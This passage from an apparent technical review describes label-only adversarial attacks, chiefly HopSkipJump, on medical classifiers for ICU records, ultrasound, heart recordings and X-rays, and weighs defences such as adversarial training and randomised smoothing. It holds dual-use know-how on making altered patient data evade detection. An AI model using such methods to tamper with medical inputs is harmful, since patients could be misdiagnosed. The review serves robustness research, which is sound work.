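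Itzhakev and colleagues kept each altered value within a realistic range, restricted yes-or-no values to 0 and 1, and left the uneditable values alone. Four of the remaining values depended on others in ways the attacker couldn't calculate exactly: two limits of the day's blood pressure and two values from APACHE, a score of how ill an intensive-care patient is. For each of the four, the researchers trained a regression model on unaltered records to predict the value from the rest of the record. Whenever the attack changed a record, the model predicted a new value to match. This works only if the dependent values don't depend on one another, and the researchers did not solve the harder case in which they do.

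HopSkipJump changed the prediction for 97.9% to 99.2% of the 1,000 records tested, depending on the model. It used about 120,000 queries per record, while Boundary Attack used between about 900 and 3,500. Chen and colleagues designed HopSkipJump to need fewer queries, and its high count here is due to the settings. The researchers ran up to 50 rounds, starting with a batch of 500 probes. If the batches grow with the square root of the round number, 50 rounds use about 119,500 probes, whether or not the attack still needs them. Because each record has only 45 values to change, the flat-boundary calculation suggests that 24 probes would be enough to estimate the direction to within 60 degrees. An attacker would probably need far fewer than 120,000 queries, but the study doesn't show how many.

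Boundary Attack also produced less convincing records than HopSkipJump. Itzhakev and colleagues used two programs that look for unusual data to compare each altered record with real ones that had the same predicted outcome. An isolation forest, which flags records that a few random splits can separate from the rest, flagged 95% to 97% of Boundary Attack's records but only 20% to 30% of HopSkipJump's. An autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild normal records and flags those it rebuilds badly, rarely caught more than 10% to 15% of HopSkipJump's. At the thresholds used, both programs flagged about 3% to 4% of real records by mistake.

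Most of HopSkipJump's records passed both checks. This doesn't prove that they were medically possible, because a program that looks for unusual data can miss a contradiction that a nurse would spot at once. But the result is more informative about patient data than the accuracy losses in the vital-signs study, which didn't test whether the altered readings were consistent with each other.

Someone who edits records by hand would care more about how many values the attack changes. HopSkipJump's random probes touch every value it can change, so it tends to spread small changes across the whole record. Itzhakev and colleagues also tried transfer attacks, which changed fewer values and queried the target once. These succeeded on only 8% to 49% of the intensive-care records, but a few altered values would be much easier to pass off as a clerical mistake.

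### Ultrasound and skin images

The most detailed label-only test on medical images used an attack other than HopSkipJump. In *Semantic-Aware Adaptive Binary Search for Hard-Label Black-Box Attack*, Ma, Lucke and colleagues (2024) took 3,378 breast ultrasound images, half benign and half malignant, set aside 700 for testing, and trained five standard networks on the rest. The networks labelled between 80.7% and 87.83% of unaltered images correctly.

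The new attack changes RayS, the search through plus and minus signs, in two ways. It measures the distance to the boundary roughly at first and precisely only near the allowed limit, whereas RayS uses the same high precision every time, even when the current image is far from good enough. It also uses a second network to outline the tumour and the breast tissue, and spends fewer queries trying new signs outside them.

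With a limit of 10,000 queries, the attack succeeded on 99.52% to 100% of the images that the networks had labelled correctly. Against a ResNet-50, it needed 313 queries on average, 23.96% fewer than RayS, and its median was 169.5, compared with 248.5 for RayS. The rough-then-precise measurement accounted for nearly all of this reduction, lowering the average by 21.47% when used alone. The anatomical outline, which showed where the tumour was, lowered it by only 3.87%.

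The attack could change each pixel by up to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 13 of 255 steps. Ma, Lucke and colleagues' image-quality scores correspond to a root-mean-square change of about 10 steps, although they call the results imperceptible. The outline limits where the attack tries new signs, not which pixels it changes, so the perturbation covers nearly the whole image. Far smaller changes were visible on Bortsova and colleagues' chest X-rays. Changes may be harder to see on ultrasound images, which are grainier, but no radiologist checked whether these were visible.

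According to Ma, Lucke and colleagues, RayS needs several hundred queries on everyday photographs but far more on some ultrasound images, perhaps partly because it has only one wrong label to aim for. It took more than 400 queries for 29.51% of the ultrasound test images and more than 600 for 15%. The new attack reduced those shares to 15.68% and 9.61%. The comparison did not include HopSkipJump, so the study doesn't show how many queries HopSkipJump would need.

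Noise that isn't tailored to a medical model can also worsen its performance. In *Impact of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Skin Imaging*, Moniak and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2025) added three kinds of noise to skin images: uniform noise, noise shaped by a Gaussian mask, and noise confined to regions outlined by a program. Accuracy fell by up to 23.75%. The F1 score, which combines the share of cases a model finds with the share of its alarms that are right, fell by as much as 50%. The drop in F1 is more worrying because, if few of the moles are malignant, a model can miss many of the malignant ones without losing much accuracy.

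They describe these as black-box attacks, but adding noise doesn't involve searching for a wrong label, as HopSkipJump does. A directed change can reduce accuracy far more. In *Addressing Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks in Smart Healthcare Perspectives*, Selvakkumar, Pal and Jadidi (2021) used the gradient of a mole classifier to alter 300 test images, and accuracy fell from 88% to 11%. The comparison is only rough, since the models and the sizes of the changes may have differed. The noise result also matters to clinics that are never attacked, because a poor camera or bad lighting can add noise too.

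### What counted as success

A success rate from one of these studies can't stand beside a rate from another without a look at what each one counted.

| Data | What counted as success | Check on whether the input looked real |
|---|---|---|
| Heart recordings | The target label, with the distance as the result | The researchers' own eyes |
| Vital signs | Lower accuracy, or the target label | None described |
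| Intensive-care records | Any wrong label, at any distance | Two programs that flag unusual records |
| Breast ultrasound | A wrong label within 0.05 per pixel and 10,000 queries | An image-quality formula |

HopSkipJump can almost always produce a wrong label if there is no limit on how much it may change the input. For intensive-care records, the share of attacks that escaped detection is therefore a better measure than the roughly 98% success rate. The ultrasound success rate is stricter because it includes a limit on the change, although that limit is generous. Both studies also left out inputs that the model had got wrong before the attack, so their results don't include the ordinary mistakes that a hospital using the model would also have to deal with. For intensive care, the researchers kept only the 69% of test records that the target and substitute models had both labelled correctly.

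None of the headline figures separates dangerous errors from harmless ones. Changing atrial fibrillation to a normal rhythm could keep a patient from getting drugs that prevent a stroke, while changing a normal rhythm to "too noisy" would probably lead to a second recording, but Nemoto and colleagues count both in the same median. The ultrasound study likewise combines cancers labelled benign with benign lumps labelled malignant, although a missed cancer is usually much worse than an unnecessary biopsy.

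The intensive-care result would probably worry a hospital most if the model's prediction affected care without anyone rereading the record, because most of the altered records also passed an automatic check. The ultrasound result is worrying because anyone who can run the software could make the few hundred queries needed, although a radiologist might see the noise. The median heart recording needed 15,000 queries to reach a distance that Nemoto and colleagues weren't sure would go unnoticed.

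Some recent studies of other attacks have had medically trained people assess the altered images. In *When Background Matters*, three medical interns, supervised by a senior expert, rated 30 altered images from each kind of scan. In *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, clinicians assessed X-rays that an image generator had altered. The attack reduced the classifier's AUC to 0.44, slightly worse than guessing, but according to the paper, the clinicians judged that the images remained clinically stable. Neither attack works like HopSkipJump, but a similar panel could assess the heart recordings that HopSkipJump altered.

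*Attacking Medical Vision-Language Models with Query-Based Zero-Order Optimization* (2026) describes an attack on newer models that read scans and answer multiple-choice questions, including Google's MedGemma. The attack changed the models' answers on more than 40% of the questions they had originally got right. It needs the model's scores for its next word, so it wouldn't work on a service that shows only the answer.

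Tests on finished products are closer to what a clinic or patient would face. *Mobile applications for skin cancer detection are vulnerable to physical camera-based adversarial attacks* tested three phone apps by putting transparent stickers on the camera, without access to the apps' models. For attacks that depend on queries, *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* (2025) found that commercial cloud services were harder to fool than earlier papers had suggested, and attributed this to common mistakes in how researchers test. DPAttack's perfect score against Google's image-labelling service is an exception, but a hospital's own system may not fail as often as a model on a researcher's computer.

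## Defences that change how the model is trained or built

HopSkipJump relies only on where a model's label changes, which is called the decision boundary. A defence built into the model can therefore obstruct the attack only by moving this boundary further from real inputs or by giving it a shape that is hard to search. Some well-known defences do neither, because they were designed to stop attackers who use the model's gradient.

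### Hiding the gradient

In defensive distillation, a developer trains one network, then trains a second with the same structure to reproduce the first one's scores. During training, both networks divide their raw outputs by a constant, called the temperature, before turning them into scores. Afterwards the developer sets the temperature back to 1, which pushes the scores towards 0 or 1.

In a two-class mole classifier, the score for "malignant" is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the raw output for "malignant" minus the raw output for "benign". A score of 0.8 corresponds to a z of 1.39. If the temperature during training was 100, the second network must produce a z of about 139 to match that score. At a temperature of 1, the same z gives a score so close to 1 that a computer stores it as exactly 1. A slight change to the photograph might lower z to 138, but the stored score would still be 1, so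 a white-box attacker who computes the gradient from the scores gets zero and has no direction to follow.

The label is "malignant" whenever z is above 0. Dividing z by 100 doesn't change its sign, so the boundary is in the same place at every temperature. Training the second network may shift the boundary a little, but nothing in the method pushes it away from real images.

Chen and colleagues tested HopSkipJump on a distilled model for handwritten digits. Within an L-infinity limit of 0.3, the attack succeeded on 86% of images with 1,000 queries and 99% with 50,000. Within an L2 distance of 3, it succeeded on 91% with 2,000 queries. The L-infinity limit is generous, but distillation doesn't seem to have made it harder to meet. On an undefended digit model, the attack's median L-infinity distance after 1,000 queries was 0.235.

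With 1,000 queries, Boundary Attack produced no adversarial examples against the defended models. A developer who had tested distillation with that attack and a small query budget might have concluded that the defence worked.

### Moving the boundary

Adversarial training changes the boundary itself. *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* writes it as two nested problems:

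minimise over θ the average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

Here θ stands for the model's weights, f_θ for the model, x for a training image with correct label y, and L for the loss, which is large when the model is wrong. The inner problem is to find the perturbation δ, within a limit ε, that raises the loss most, and the outer problem is to find weights that keep that loss small. In practice, the developer attacks the current model on a batch of training images, adjusts the weights so that the model labels the altered images correctly, and then attacks the adjusted model on the next batch.

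If the training works, changing any or all of a training image's pixel values by up to ε each won't move the image across the model's decision boundary. An attacker then has to make a larger change, whether they can see the model's gradients, its scores or only its labels. The protection also has to hold for images the model hasn't trained on, so it needs to be tested on them.

Chen and colleagues ran HopSkipJump on a publicly available, adversarially trained digit model. With 50,000 queries and the same L-infinity limit of 0.3, it succeeded on 11.0% of images, compared with 99% for the distilled model. BIM, a white-box attack that takes repeated steps along the gradient, succeeded on 7.4%. The share of vulnerable images was therefore higher than the BIM result suggested, and it may be higher than 11.0%. Chen and colleagues chose digits because adversarial training works best on them, so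 the test favoured the defence.

Newer tests on ImageNet photographs suggest the same, though they did not include HopSkipJump. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) ran other black-box attacks against adversarially trained models. SignFlip is the closest of these to HopSkipJump. It is a label-only attack that flips the signs of randomly chosen entries in the perturbation. The table compares SignFlip's success rate with that of AutoAttack, a standard test that uses full access to the model. The tests used 5,000 images and an L-infinity limit of 4/255.

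| Adversarially trained model | SignFlip | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 4.60% | 50.53% |
| ResNet-50 | 4.29% | 43.84% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 1.42% | 25.95% |
| Swin-L | 1.65% | 25.98% |

The last two models are much larger, and their developers combined adversarial training with heavy data augmentation (training on many altered copies of each image).

SignFlip's low success rates make the defence look more effective than it was. Even against an undefended ResNet-50, SignFlip was one of only two attacks out of 13 that succeeded on fewer than 40% of images. Against the defended ResNet-50, AutoAttack found adversarial examples within the limit for many images, while SignFlip succeeded about a tenth as often. When Djilani and colleagues raised the limit to 16/255 and doubled the query budget, SignFlip's success rate against ordinary adversarial training rose above 20%.

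Attackers can also use published defences to improve their attacks. GHOST, a transfer attack, succeeded on 0.53% of images against Swin-L when its substitute was an ordinary model, and on 8.16% when the substitute was adversarially trained. Adversarially trained substitutes made attacks on an undefended model less successful, so the attacker has to guess how the target was trained, which HopSkipJump does not require.

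### What the protection costs in accuracy

The survey tested adversarial training on medical images. It used a ResNet-18, a small version of the standard image network, and a limit of 8/255 in training. The table shows the percentage of images the models labelled correctly without an attack and under AutoAttack with a limit of 4/255.

| Task | Ordinary model, no attack | Adversarially trained, no attack | Ordinary model, attacked | Adversarially trained, attacked |
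|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina, two classes | 71.3 | 58.8 | 0.0 | 52.3 |
| Retina, several classes | 50.0 | 46.7 | 0.0 | 35.0 |
| Skin, two classes | 64.9 | 61.2 | 8.4 | 48.4 |
| Skin, several classes | 60.0 | 52.0 | 0.8 | 35.5 |

On the two-class retinal task, the loss of 12.5 percentage points of accuracy means that one more patient in eight gets a wrong answer when nobody is attacking. In return, the model is right about half the time under attack instead of never. Tossing a coin would do about as well, so a clinic could do little with the model's answers under attack.

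These models were weak to begin with, and the retinal ones had only 960 training images. A larger network did better on the tasks with several classes, but its accuracy also fell, from 63.7% to 57.9% on retinal images and from 69.6% to 62.4% on skin images.

Adversarial training doesn't always reduce accuracy on unattacked images. On the two-class skin task, a variant called HAT reached 68.6% without an attack, better than the ordinary model, and 44.1% under AutoAttack at 4/255. On the two-class retinal task, it still lost almost nine points without an attack. For chest X-rays, the AUC was about the same with ordinary adversarial training (0.714) as without it (0.710). The training gave useful protection against a white-box attack limited to 1/255, raising the AUC from 0.233 to 0.671. At 4/255, the defended model's AUC was 0.531, barely better than guessing.

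A HopSkipJump attacker would probably do no more damage than AutoAttack within the same limit, since they have much less information. These results don't show how many queries the attacker would need. The results show that the protection would cause more mistakes in a hospital's everyday use of the model, though an attack may never happen. Accepting those mistakes in return for the protection seems a poor trade for the retinal model and a reasonable one for the X-ray model.

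Chen and colleagues also suggest adding an "unknown" class for inputs on which the model has low confidence, but they did not test this. An attacker who needed a "benign" result could still run HopSkipJump by counting "unknown" as a failure. The image would then have to cross the whole band of uncertain inputs, so the perturbation would be larger. The clinic would have to send more real borderline cases to a doctor, though many clinics might prefer that to a less accurate classifier.

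### Retraining on HopSkipJump's own examples

One version of adversarial training that takes less computation is to run HopSkipJump once, add the results to the training data with their correct labels, and retrain the model. Alhomoud, Alharbi and Altorkmani (2026) tried this in *FlowerSec* on a model that detects attacks on wireless sensor networks. The model isn't medical, but like many models that use patient data, it is an ensemble of decision trees that takes a short table of numbers as input.

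The model uses eight features to sort network traffic into normal traffic and several kinds of attack. HopSkipJump made 80 of 100 malicious records pass as normal. The median L2 distance was 2.764 on the model's scaled features. None of the 80 came from flooding attacks, which overwhelm a network with traffic and are hard to disguise without stopping the flood.

Alhomoud and colleagues then added 181 HopSkipJump examples to the training data and retrained the model. In a fresh batch of 100 attacks, 76 succeeded, compared with 82 before retraining, although they report the earlier figure as 80 elsewhere. With batches of 100, chance could easily produce a drop of either size. Retraining lowered the model's F1 score, averaged over the classes, only slightly, from 0.9494 to 0.9470.

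The effect was small partly because HopSkipJump returns a point only just across the boundary. The model can label that point correctly by moving the boundary a tiny distance, and the next attack finds the new boundary. The training data also included only 181 such points among hundreds of thousands of records. Full adversarial training attacks the model again after every adjustment, so it keeps moving the boundary.

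Retraining may have had some benefit that the success count doesn't measure. The attack had no limit on distance, so retraining could have forced it to make larger changes without stopping it. Alhomoud and colleagues report distances only for the original model, so their results don't show whether this happened.

### Networks with only two outputs per unit

Using a sign-activation network as a defence changes how the model is built. In *Accurate and adversarially robust classification of medical images and ECG time-series*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2020) used HopSkipJump to measure how well such networks resist attack on medical data.

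Each hidden unit in an ordinary network computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a smooth curve. A unit in a sign-activation network outputs only 1 or −1, depending on which side of a threshold the sum falls. Most small changes to the input don't change any unit's output, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and the usual training method, which follows the gradient, doesn't work.

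The group trains these networks by stochastic coordinate descent, which tries changes and keeps the ones that help:

1. Start with random weights.
2. Draw a random part of the training data, 75% of it for images and 25% for heart recordings, and a random set of weights for one unit.
3. Add or subtract a small fixed amount from each of those weights. After each change, compute the weighted sums for the training inputs and try a threshold halfway between each pair of neighbouring sums. Use the threshold with the smallest loss.
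4. Do this for the output unit, then for a randomly chosen hidden unit, and repeat.

Suppose two healthy inputs have sums of 1 and 2, and two diseased ones have sums of 6 and 7. The possible thresholds are 1.5, 4 and 6.5, and a threshold of 4 separates the two groups without error.

Yang and colleagues tested two versions. SCD01 minimises the number of wrong answers, while SCDCE minimises cross-entropy, the usual loss, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily. Because the result depends on the random start, they trained each version 100 times and took a majority vote. They also used majority votes for the comparison models, with 100 copies of most and ten copies of the larger convolutional networks, so voting alone can't explain the differences.

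Yang and colleagues measured robustness by adversarial distortion, the smallest perturbation found that changes the label. They ran HopSkipJump ten times on each input, with up to 100 rounds a run, and kept the smallest L2 distance. With the batch sizes that Chen and colleagues recommend, that comes to about 670,000 probes per input. Each input typically took several hours, so Yang and colleagues tested only five images from each image collection.

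### Accuracy and distance on images

The two tasks were telling pneumonia from normal lungs on chest X-rays and telling apart two types of colorectal tissue. All images were 96 by 96 pixels. MLP is the same kind of network as the sign-activation ones but with smooth units, and LeNet is a small convolutional network.

| Model | X-ray accuracy | X-ray distance | Tissue accuracy | Tissue distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
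| SCD01 | 90.7% | 12.3 | 99.6% | 23.1 |
| SCDCE | 91.3% | 14.8 | 99.6% | 29.7 |
| MLP | 88.7% | 13.6 | 100% | 8.5 |
| LeNet | 92.6% | 3.2 | 99.6% | 22.8 |
| ResNet18 | 94.3% | 0.5 | 99.6% | 23.1 |
| Random forest | 84.7% | 10.7 | 100% | 19.3 |

The 2020 paper reports an average of 24.1 for SCD01 on tissue, but the five distances average 23.1. For X-rays, it reports averages of 3.2 for LeNet and 0.5 for ResNet18, but the listed distances average 2.0 and 1.7. The reported X-ray averages are correct, and the error is in the distances. *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks based on Stochastic Descent Sign Activation Networks* (Yang, Shih and Roshan, 2022) lists the same five X-rays, which shows that the earlier table swapped the two models' values for the first two images.

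SCDCE has the largest average distance on both tasks. On the X-rays, it is three percentage points less accurate than ResNet18, but the attack had to change the image about 28 times as much. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the X-rays have a single grey channel, SCDCE's 14.8 is a root-mean-square change of about 39 of 255 brightness steps, which anyone looking at the image would notice, while ResNet18's 0.5 is a change of between one and two steps.

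On the X-rays, most of the advantage over ResNet18 seems to come from using a simple network rather than from the sign units, because MLP's distance of 13.6 is nearly as large as SCDCE's and larger than SCD01's. On tissue, however, MLP has the smallest distance, and ResNet18 does as well as SCD01.

Five images are too few to rank the models reliably, and a different five could easily have changed the ranking. SCDCE had the largest distance on only six of the ten images. On one tissue image, the attack needed a distance of between 2.8 and 7 whichever model it targeted, while on another it needed more than 30 for every model except MLP.

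The tissue task was also unusually easy, because Yang and colleagues chose the two tissue types, out of eight, that gave the highest accuracy. Chen and colleagues thought simpler tasks might make models harder to fool, so distances on this task may be larger than for a difficult diagnosis.

### Accuracy and distance on heartbeats

Yang and colleagues used more inputs in the heartbeat tests. They attacked 37 heartbeats from the PTB collection, which the models classified as normal or abnormal, and 21 from the MIT-BIH collection, which has five classes. Each heartbeat consists of 187 readings. BNN, a binary network, also uses sign units but is trained with an approximate gradient.

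| Model | PTB accuracy | PTB distance | MIT-BIH accuracy | MIT-BIH distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCD01 | 91.1% | 0.18 | 96.4% | 0.35 |
| SCDCE | 93.3% | 0.10 | 96.6% | 0.39 |
| BNN | 80.4% | 0.14 | 86.3% | 0.24 |
| MLP | 96.1% | 0.08 | 97.1% | 0.15 |
| Convolutional network | 99.6% | 0.10 | 99.9% | 0.22 |
| Random forest | 97.6% | 0.14 | 97.5% | 0.27 |

On the PTB heartbeats, SCDCE tied with the convolutional network and came behind both BNN and the random forest. SCD01 led with an average distance of 0.18, compared with 0.10 for the convolutional network. But it made about 22 times as many ordinary mistakes, mislabelling 8.9% of heartbeats where the convolutional network mislabelled 0.4%.

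The result on MIT-BIH is better for the defence. SCDCE's distance was 77% larger than the convolutional network's, and its error rate was 3.4%, compared with 0.1%. If the readings run from 0 to 1, a distance of 0.39 is a root-mean-square change of about 3% of the full scale. Yang and colleagues show only one heartbeat. Its versions altered to fool the sign networks have extra spikes, while most of the other altered versions look close to the original. They expect people or software would notice such spikes, but they did not test either.

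### The 2022 follow-up

The journal paper reports results on the same five X-rays and five tissue images, adds five brain MRI scans, and leaves out the heartbeats. It also introduces SCDCEBNN, a version of SCDCE whose weights can take only two values.

Yang and colleagues report that SCDCEBNN had the largest average distance on the brain scans, at 13.7. But the five distances they list for that model average 12.2, and those for SCDCE average 13.9, so SCDCE has the largest average. Most of the other brain-scan averages don't match the listed distances either. Some values are also repeated across models for the same image, such as 8.75 for both SCD01 and LeNet, which looks like a copying error. The brain-scan results are therefore weak evidence for either SCDCE or SCDCEBNN.

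The 2022 paper also tested adversarial images made against one model on the others. The sign networks SCD01 and SCDCE labelled 88.89% of them correctly, MLP and LeNet 81.48%, and ResNet18 38.89%. The first two percentages match 24 and 22 correct answers out of 27, so the sign networks may have beaten MLP and LeNet by only two images. HopSkipJump images are also a mild test of transfer, because they lie just past the decision boundary of the model they were made for.

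### Whether a larger distance means a stronger model

Each of these distances is only an upper limit on the distance to the nearest misclassified input. If HopSkipJump works less well on one model than on another, the first model will therefore appear more robust even if its nearest errors are just as close. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that finding the exact minimum distance is computationally intractable in general for common kinds of neural networks and tree ensembles, and they describe their distances as estimates.

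Sign-activation networks could plausibly cause this problem. Their output changes in jumps, so they do not meet the smoothness conditions of Chen and colleagues' theorems, and their boundary is made of many flat pieces that meet at corners. HopSkipJump's probes show which way the nearest piece faces, but that may be of little help in finding the point on the whole boundary closest to the original input.

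The two-number example shows how this can happen. The original is (0, 0) and the label flips when x1 + x2 is greater than 1, so the nearest error is just past (0.5, 0.5), at a distance of 0.707. A staircase can replace this straight boundary. One set of units switches on as x1 reaches 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, a second set does the same for x2, and the label flips when at least four units are on. The nearest error is still at (0.5, 0.5).

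Starting from (0, 2), the binary search reaches the staircase at (0, 1). A small move up or down from there affects the label, but a small move left or right doesn't, because x1 is far from its first threshold, so the estimated direction is straight up. Every round, the attack steps up, searches back down and arrives at (0, 1) again. It returns a distance of 1, so the staircase model looks 41% more robust than the straight one, although their nearest errors are equally far away.

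The effect may be weaker in a real vote of 100 networks, because the vote has many more and smaller steps and longer probes could reach past a single step. But the example also shows that the distance can stop falling because the attack is stuck, so a distance that levels off is poor evidence that the attack has found the minimum. The 2022 paper chose 100 rounds because the distances for one image had levelled off after about 90.

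In the group's own results, SCD01's average distance on the five X-rays fell from 12.3 in 2020 to 9.3 in 2022, while the other models' distances stayed the same. SCD01's accuracy was unchanged, which suggests that the group attacked the same model again and found closer errors. In the 2020 paper, every image attack started from one fixed image, whereas the 2022 paper describes starting from a pool of 1,000 random points. If the new starting points caused the drop, SCDCE's distances might fall as well. If the group instead retrained SCD01, retraining can change the distance by a quarter, which is more than the gap between SCDCE and MLP.

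Other studies show that how robust a model appears depends heavily on the attack used to test it. Boundary Attack made the random forest for digits look more robust than HopSkipJump did. Alhomoud and colleagues first tested their sensor-network model by changing malicious records at random by up to 20%. Fewer than 1% of the records escaped detection, and the team called the model's boundaries highly stable. HopSkipJump, which could make changes of any size, then got 80% of malicious records past the same model.

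Jumps in output alone may not explain SCDCE's large distance, because random forests and BNN also change their output in jumps but had much smaller distances on MIT-BIH. Theirs were 0.27 and 0.24, compared with 0.39 for SCDCE and 0.22 for the convolutional network. Either the sign networks are harder to fool on those heartbeats, or the particular way they are built makes the attack's search harder.

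Adversarial training has stronger support because it has held up against attacks that work in different ways, including some with full access to the model. Yang and colleagues leave white-box attacks on the sign networks to future work. One such attack would replace each sign unit with a smooth curve only to compute gradients, then check the results on the real network. If it found much smaller perturbations than HopSkipJump did, the large distances would have come from HopSkipJump's weakness. A simpler check would be to run HopSkipJump from many starting points, which should not take long for a heartbeat of 187 readings.

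## Defences that add randomness or alter the input

HopSkipJump's binary search works only if the model gives the same input the same label every time. In the two-number example, where the label flips once x1 + x2 is greater than 1, a search between (0, 0) and (0, 2) should end just above (0, 1). Suppose the model occasionally returns a random label, and gives (0, 1.5) the same label as (0, 0) when it should give the other one. The search then continues only between (0, 1.5) and (0, 2). Every later label is accurate, but the search never rechecks (0, 1.5), so it ends just above that point, at a distance of 1.5 from (0, 0) instead of 1.

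The direction estimate then also fails, because short probes around (0, 1.5) all get the same label. Even an error late in the search matters, because the probes are so short. For the 224-by-224 image at a distance of 3.88, an error on the twentieth of the 26 queries can leave the point about 50 times as far from the boundary as a typical probe moves. If each answer had a 5% chance of being wrong, about three in four searches would contain an error. The opposite error is also possible, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that the search may then end on an image that isn't adversarial.

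Random answers disrupt the probes less than the binary search, because the attack already averages the probes' results. By Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' formula, if a two-class model flips 10% of its labels at random, the attacker needs about 1.6 times as many probes to estimate an equally good direction. An attacker who can make the binary search work despite the random answers can therefore restore most of the attack's lost effectiveness.

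### Voting over nearby points

Region-based classification was one of the defences Chen and colleagues tested in 2019. The defended model labels random points from a small cube around the input and returns the majority label. The tests of this defence used handwritten digits and the noise levels its inventors suggested.

HopSkipJump became unstable because its binary search had trouble locating the boundary. Chen and colleagues fixed this by stopping the search once the remaining interval was 1% of its starting length. For the L2 attack on a digit, that takes 7 queries instead of 15. With 2,000 queries, the modified attack succeeded on 82% of images within an L-infinity distance of 0.3 and on 93% within an L2 distance of 3. The corresponding L2 success rate against the distilled model, whose answers aren't random, was 91%. With 10,000 to 50,000 queries, HopSkipJump did about as well as BPDA,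 a white-box attack adapted to randomised defences.

Such a small adjustment was probably enough because the model decides by majority vote. If 60% of the points around an image get the label "malignant" and the model samples 1,000 of them, the majority will practically never be "benign". The answers are random only in a thin band where the vote is nearly tied, and a coarser search can step over that band. Sampling more points to make the model's answers more dependable therefore also makes the attacker's search easier.

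### Noise added to every query

In *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) add Gaussian noise to each query and label the noisy version once, instead of taking a vote. Their analysis shows that the attacker learns less from each answer as the ratio of the defender's noise to the changes the attacker makes while probing increases.

With HopSkipJump's published settings, a probe on the 224-by-224 image changes a typical value by about 0.00002 of a brightness step, so noise of a single step is about 50,000 times as large. *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise for Defending Against Query-based Black-Box Attacks* (2021) argues that HopSkipJump is likely to go wrong under small noise because it assumes its current point is near the boundary.

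But the attacker can change the ratio by using longer probes. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues made them about 200 times as long on handwritten digits, and chose that length because it barely affected HopSkipJump's results on ordinary models. This seems to contradict Chen and colleagues, who found that their probe length gave the best direction estimates. The results may differ because Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also made the binary search coarser to match the longer probes, and measured the final distance rather than the angle of each estimate.

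The defender can respond by adding more noise, but this makes the model less accurate. Qin and colleagues reduce the loss of accuracy by training the model further on noisy images, and they also suggest combining the noise with adversarial training. They tested the defence on everyday photographs. The same noise could reduce accuracy more on medical images, where the evidence of disease may be faint. Because the noise changes each time, the model might also classify the same borderline scan as malignant on one run and benign on another, which a clinic would find hard to explain to the patient.

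Neither form of noise guarantees that the model is safe within a given distance of an input. The defender knows that the noise makes the attack harder, but not how hard the attack is for someone who adapts to it.

### What randomised smoothing guarantees

Randomised smoothing does provide such a distance. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proposed it in 2019. The model labels many copies of the input, each with different Gaussian noise, and returns the majority label. For two classes, if a share p of all possible noisy copies gets the winning label, no perturbation with an L2 length below

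σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the majority. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each value, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. It is 1 for a share of 84% and 2.33 for 99%.

The formula comes from the case of a flat boundary. Noise moves the input towards or away from the boundary by an amount with a standard deviation of σ, however many values the input has. If the boundary is one σ away, 84% of the copies stay on the original side. Any other shape of boundary that gives the same vote is at least as safe. In practice the defender estimates p from a sample of copies, so each answer takes many runs of the model and the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence.

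The guarantee covers every attack, including HopSkipJump with an unlimited query budget, but the guaranteed distance is small for large images. If σ is 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, the model has to read very grainy scans, with noise of about 64 steps out of 255. If it gives the same answer for 99% of the noisy copies, the guaranteed distance is 0.58. Spread over a 224-by-224 colour image, that is less than half a step per value, which nobody could see. HopSkipJump's median distance on ImageNet after 20,000 queries was larger, at 0.84.

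The same formula gives a more useful guarantee for short recordings. With noise of 5% of full scale and the same 99% agreement, the guaranteed distance is 0.12. HopSkipJump's average distances on the PTB heartbeats were between 0.08 and 0.18, so this guarantee would rule out many of the changes the attack found. Someone would need to test whether a heartbeat classifier could stay accurate under that much noise.

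### An attack built for random answers

PopSkipJump is Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' version of HopSkipJump for models whose answers vary. It treats each label as uncertain evidence, estimates how noisy the answers are, and adjusts the number of queries to match. If the answers do not vary, it behaves much like the original attack.

A simple test randomly changed a fixed share of the labels that a digit classifier returned. The table compares PopSkipJump with HopSkipJump and with a version of HopSkipJump that sends each query three times and uses the majority label. Distances are medians, shown as multiples of HopSkipJump's distance without noise, and the median number of queries is in brackets.

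| Labels changed | HopSkipJump | HopSkipJump, three answers each | PopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 (12,844) | 1.0 (38,532) | 1.0 (14,270) |
| 5% | 3.5 (13,333) | 1.2 (42,009) | 1.0 (17,856) |
| 10% | 6.0 (13,108) | 2.2 (40,813) | 1.1 (17,931) |

Random answers badly disrupted HopSkipJump, and sending each query three times only partly fixed this. PopSkipJump, a variant designed for random answers, produced adversarial inputs at nearly the same distance from the originals with about 25% more queries. A defence that changed 10% of labels would be useless in a clinic, because it would add that many mistakes on ordinary inputs.

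Simon-Gabriel and colleagues then tested randomised defences that other researchers had proposed: Gaussian noise on the input, random cropping and resizing, and dropout, which switches off random units in the network. On 500 digits and 500 CIFAR-10 photographs, the altered images PopSkipJump produced were about as close to the originals as those HopSkipJump produced on the same models without a defence. They concluded that these defences offer almost no extra robustness.

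That conclusion is about distance. The query counts are less discouraging for the defender, because at high noise levels the attack might need a million queries per image. A researcher can run that many on their own computer, but doing so would be difficult for somebody using a hospital's service.

The distances also make the attack look somewhat more effective than it would be in practice. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues measured them by using the model's true scores to move each result onto the exact boundary, which an attacker who sees only labels can't do. At that point, the original class and the adversarial one are equally likely. A dermatologist with only one chance to submit a photograph would want better odds, which would require a larger perturbation.

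### Changing the image before the model reads it

Hospital software often alters an image before classifying it, and a developer can also do this as a defence. Resizing merges neighbouring pixels and JPEG compression discards fine patterns, so either can remove part of a perturbation.

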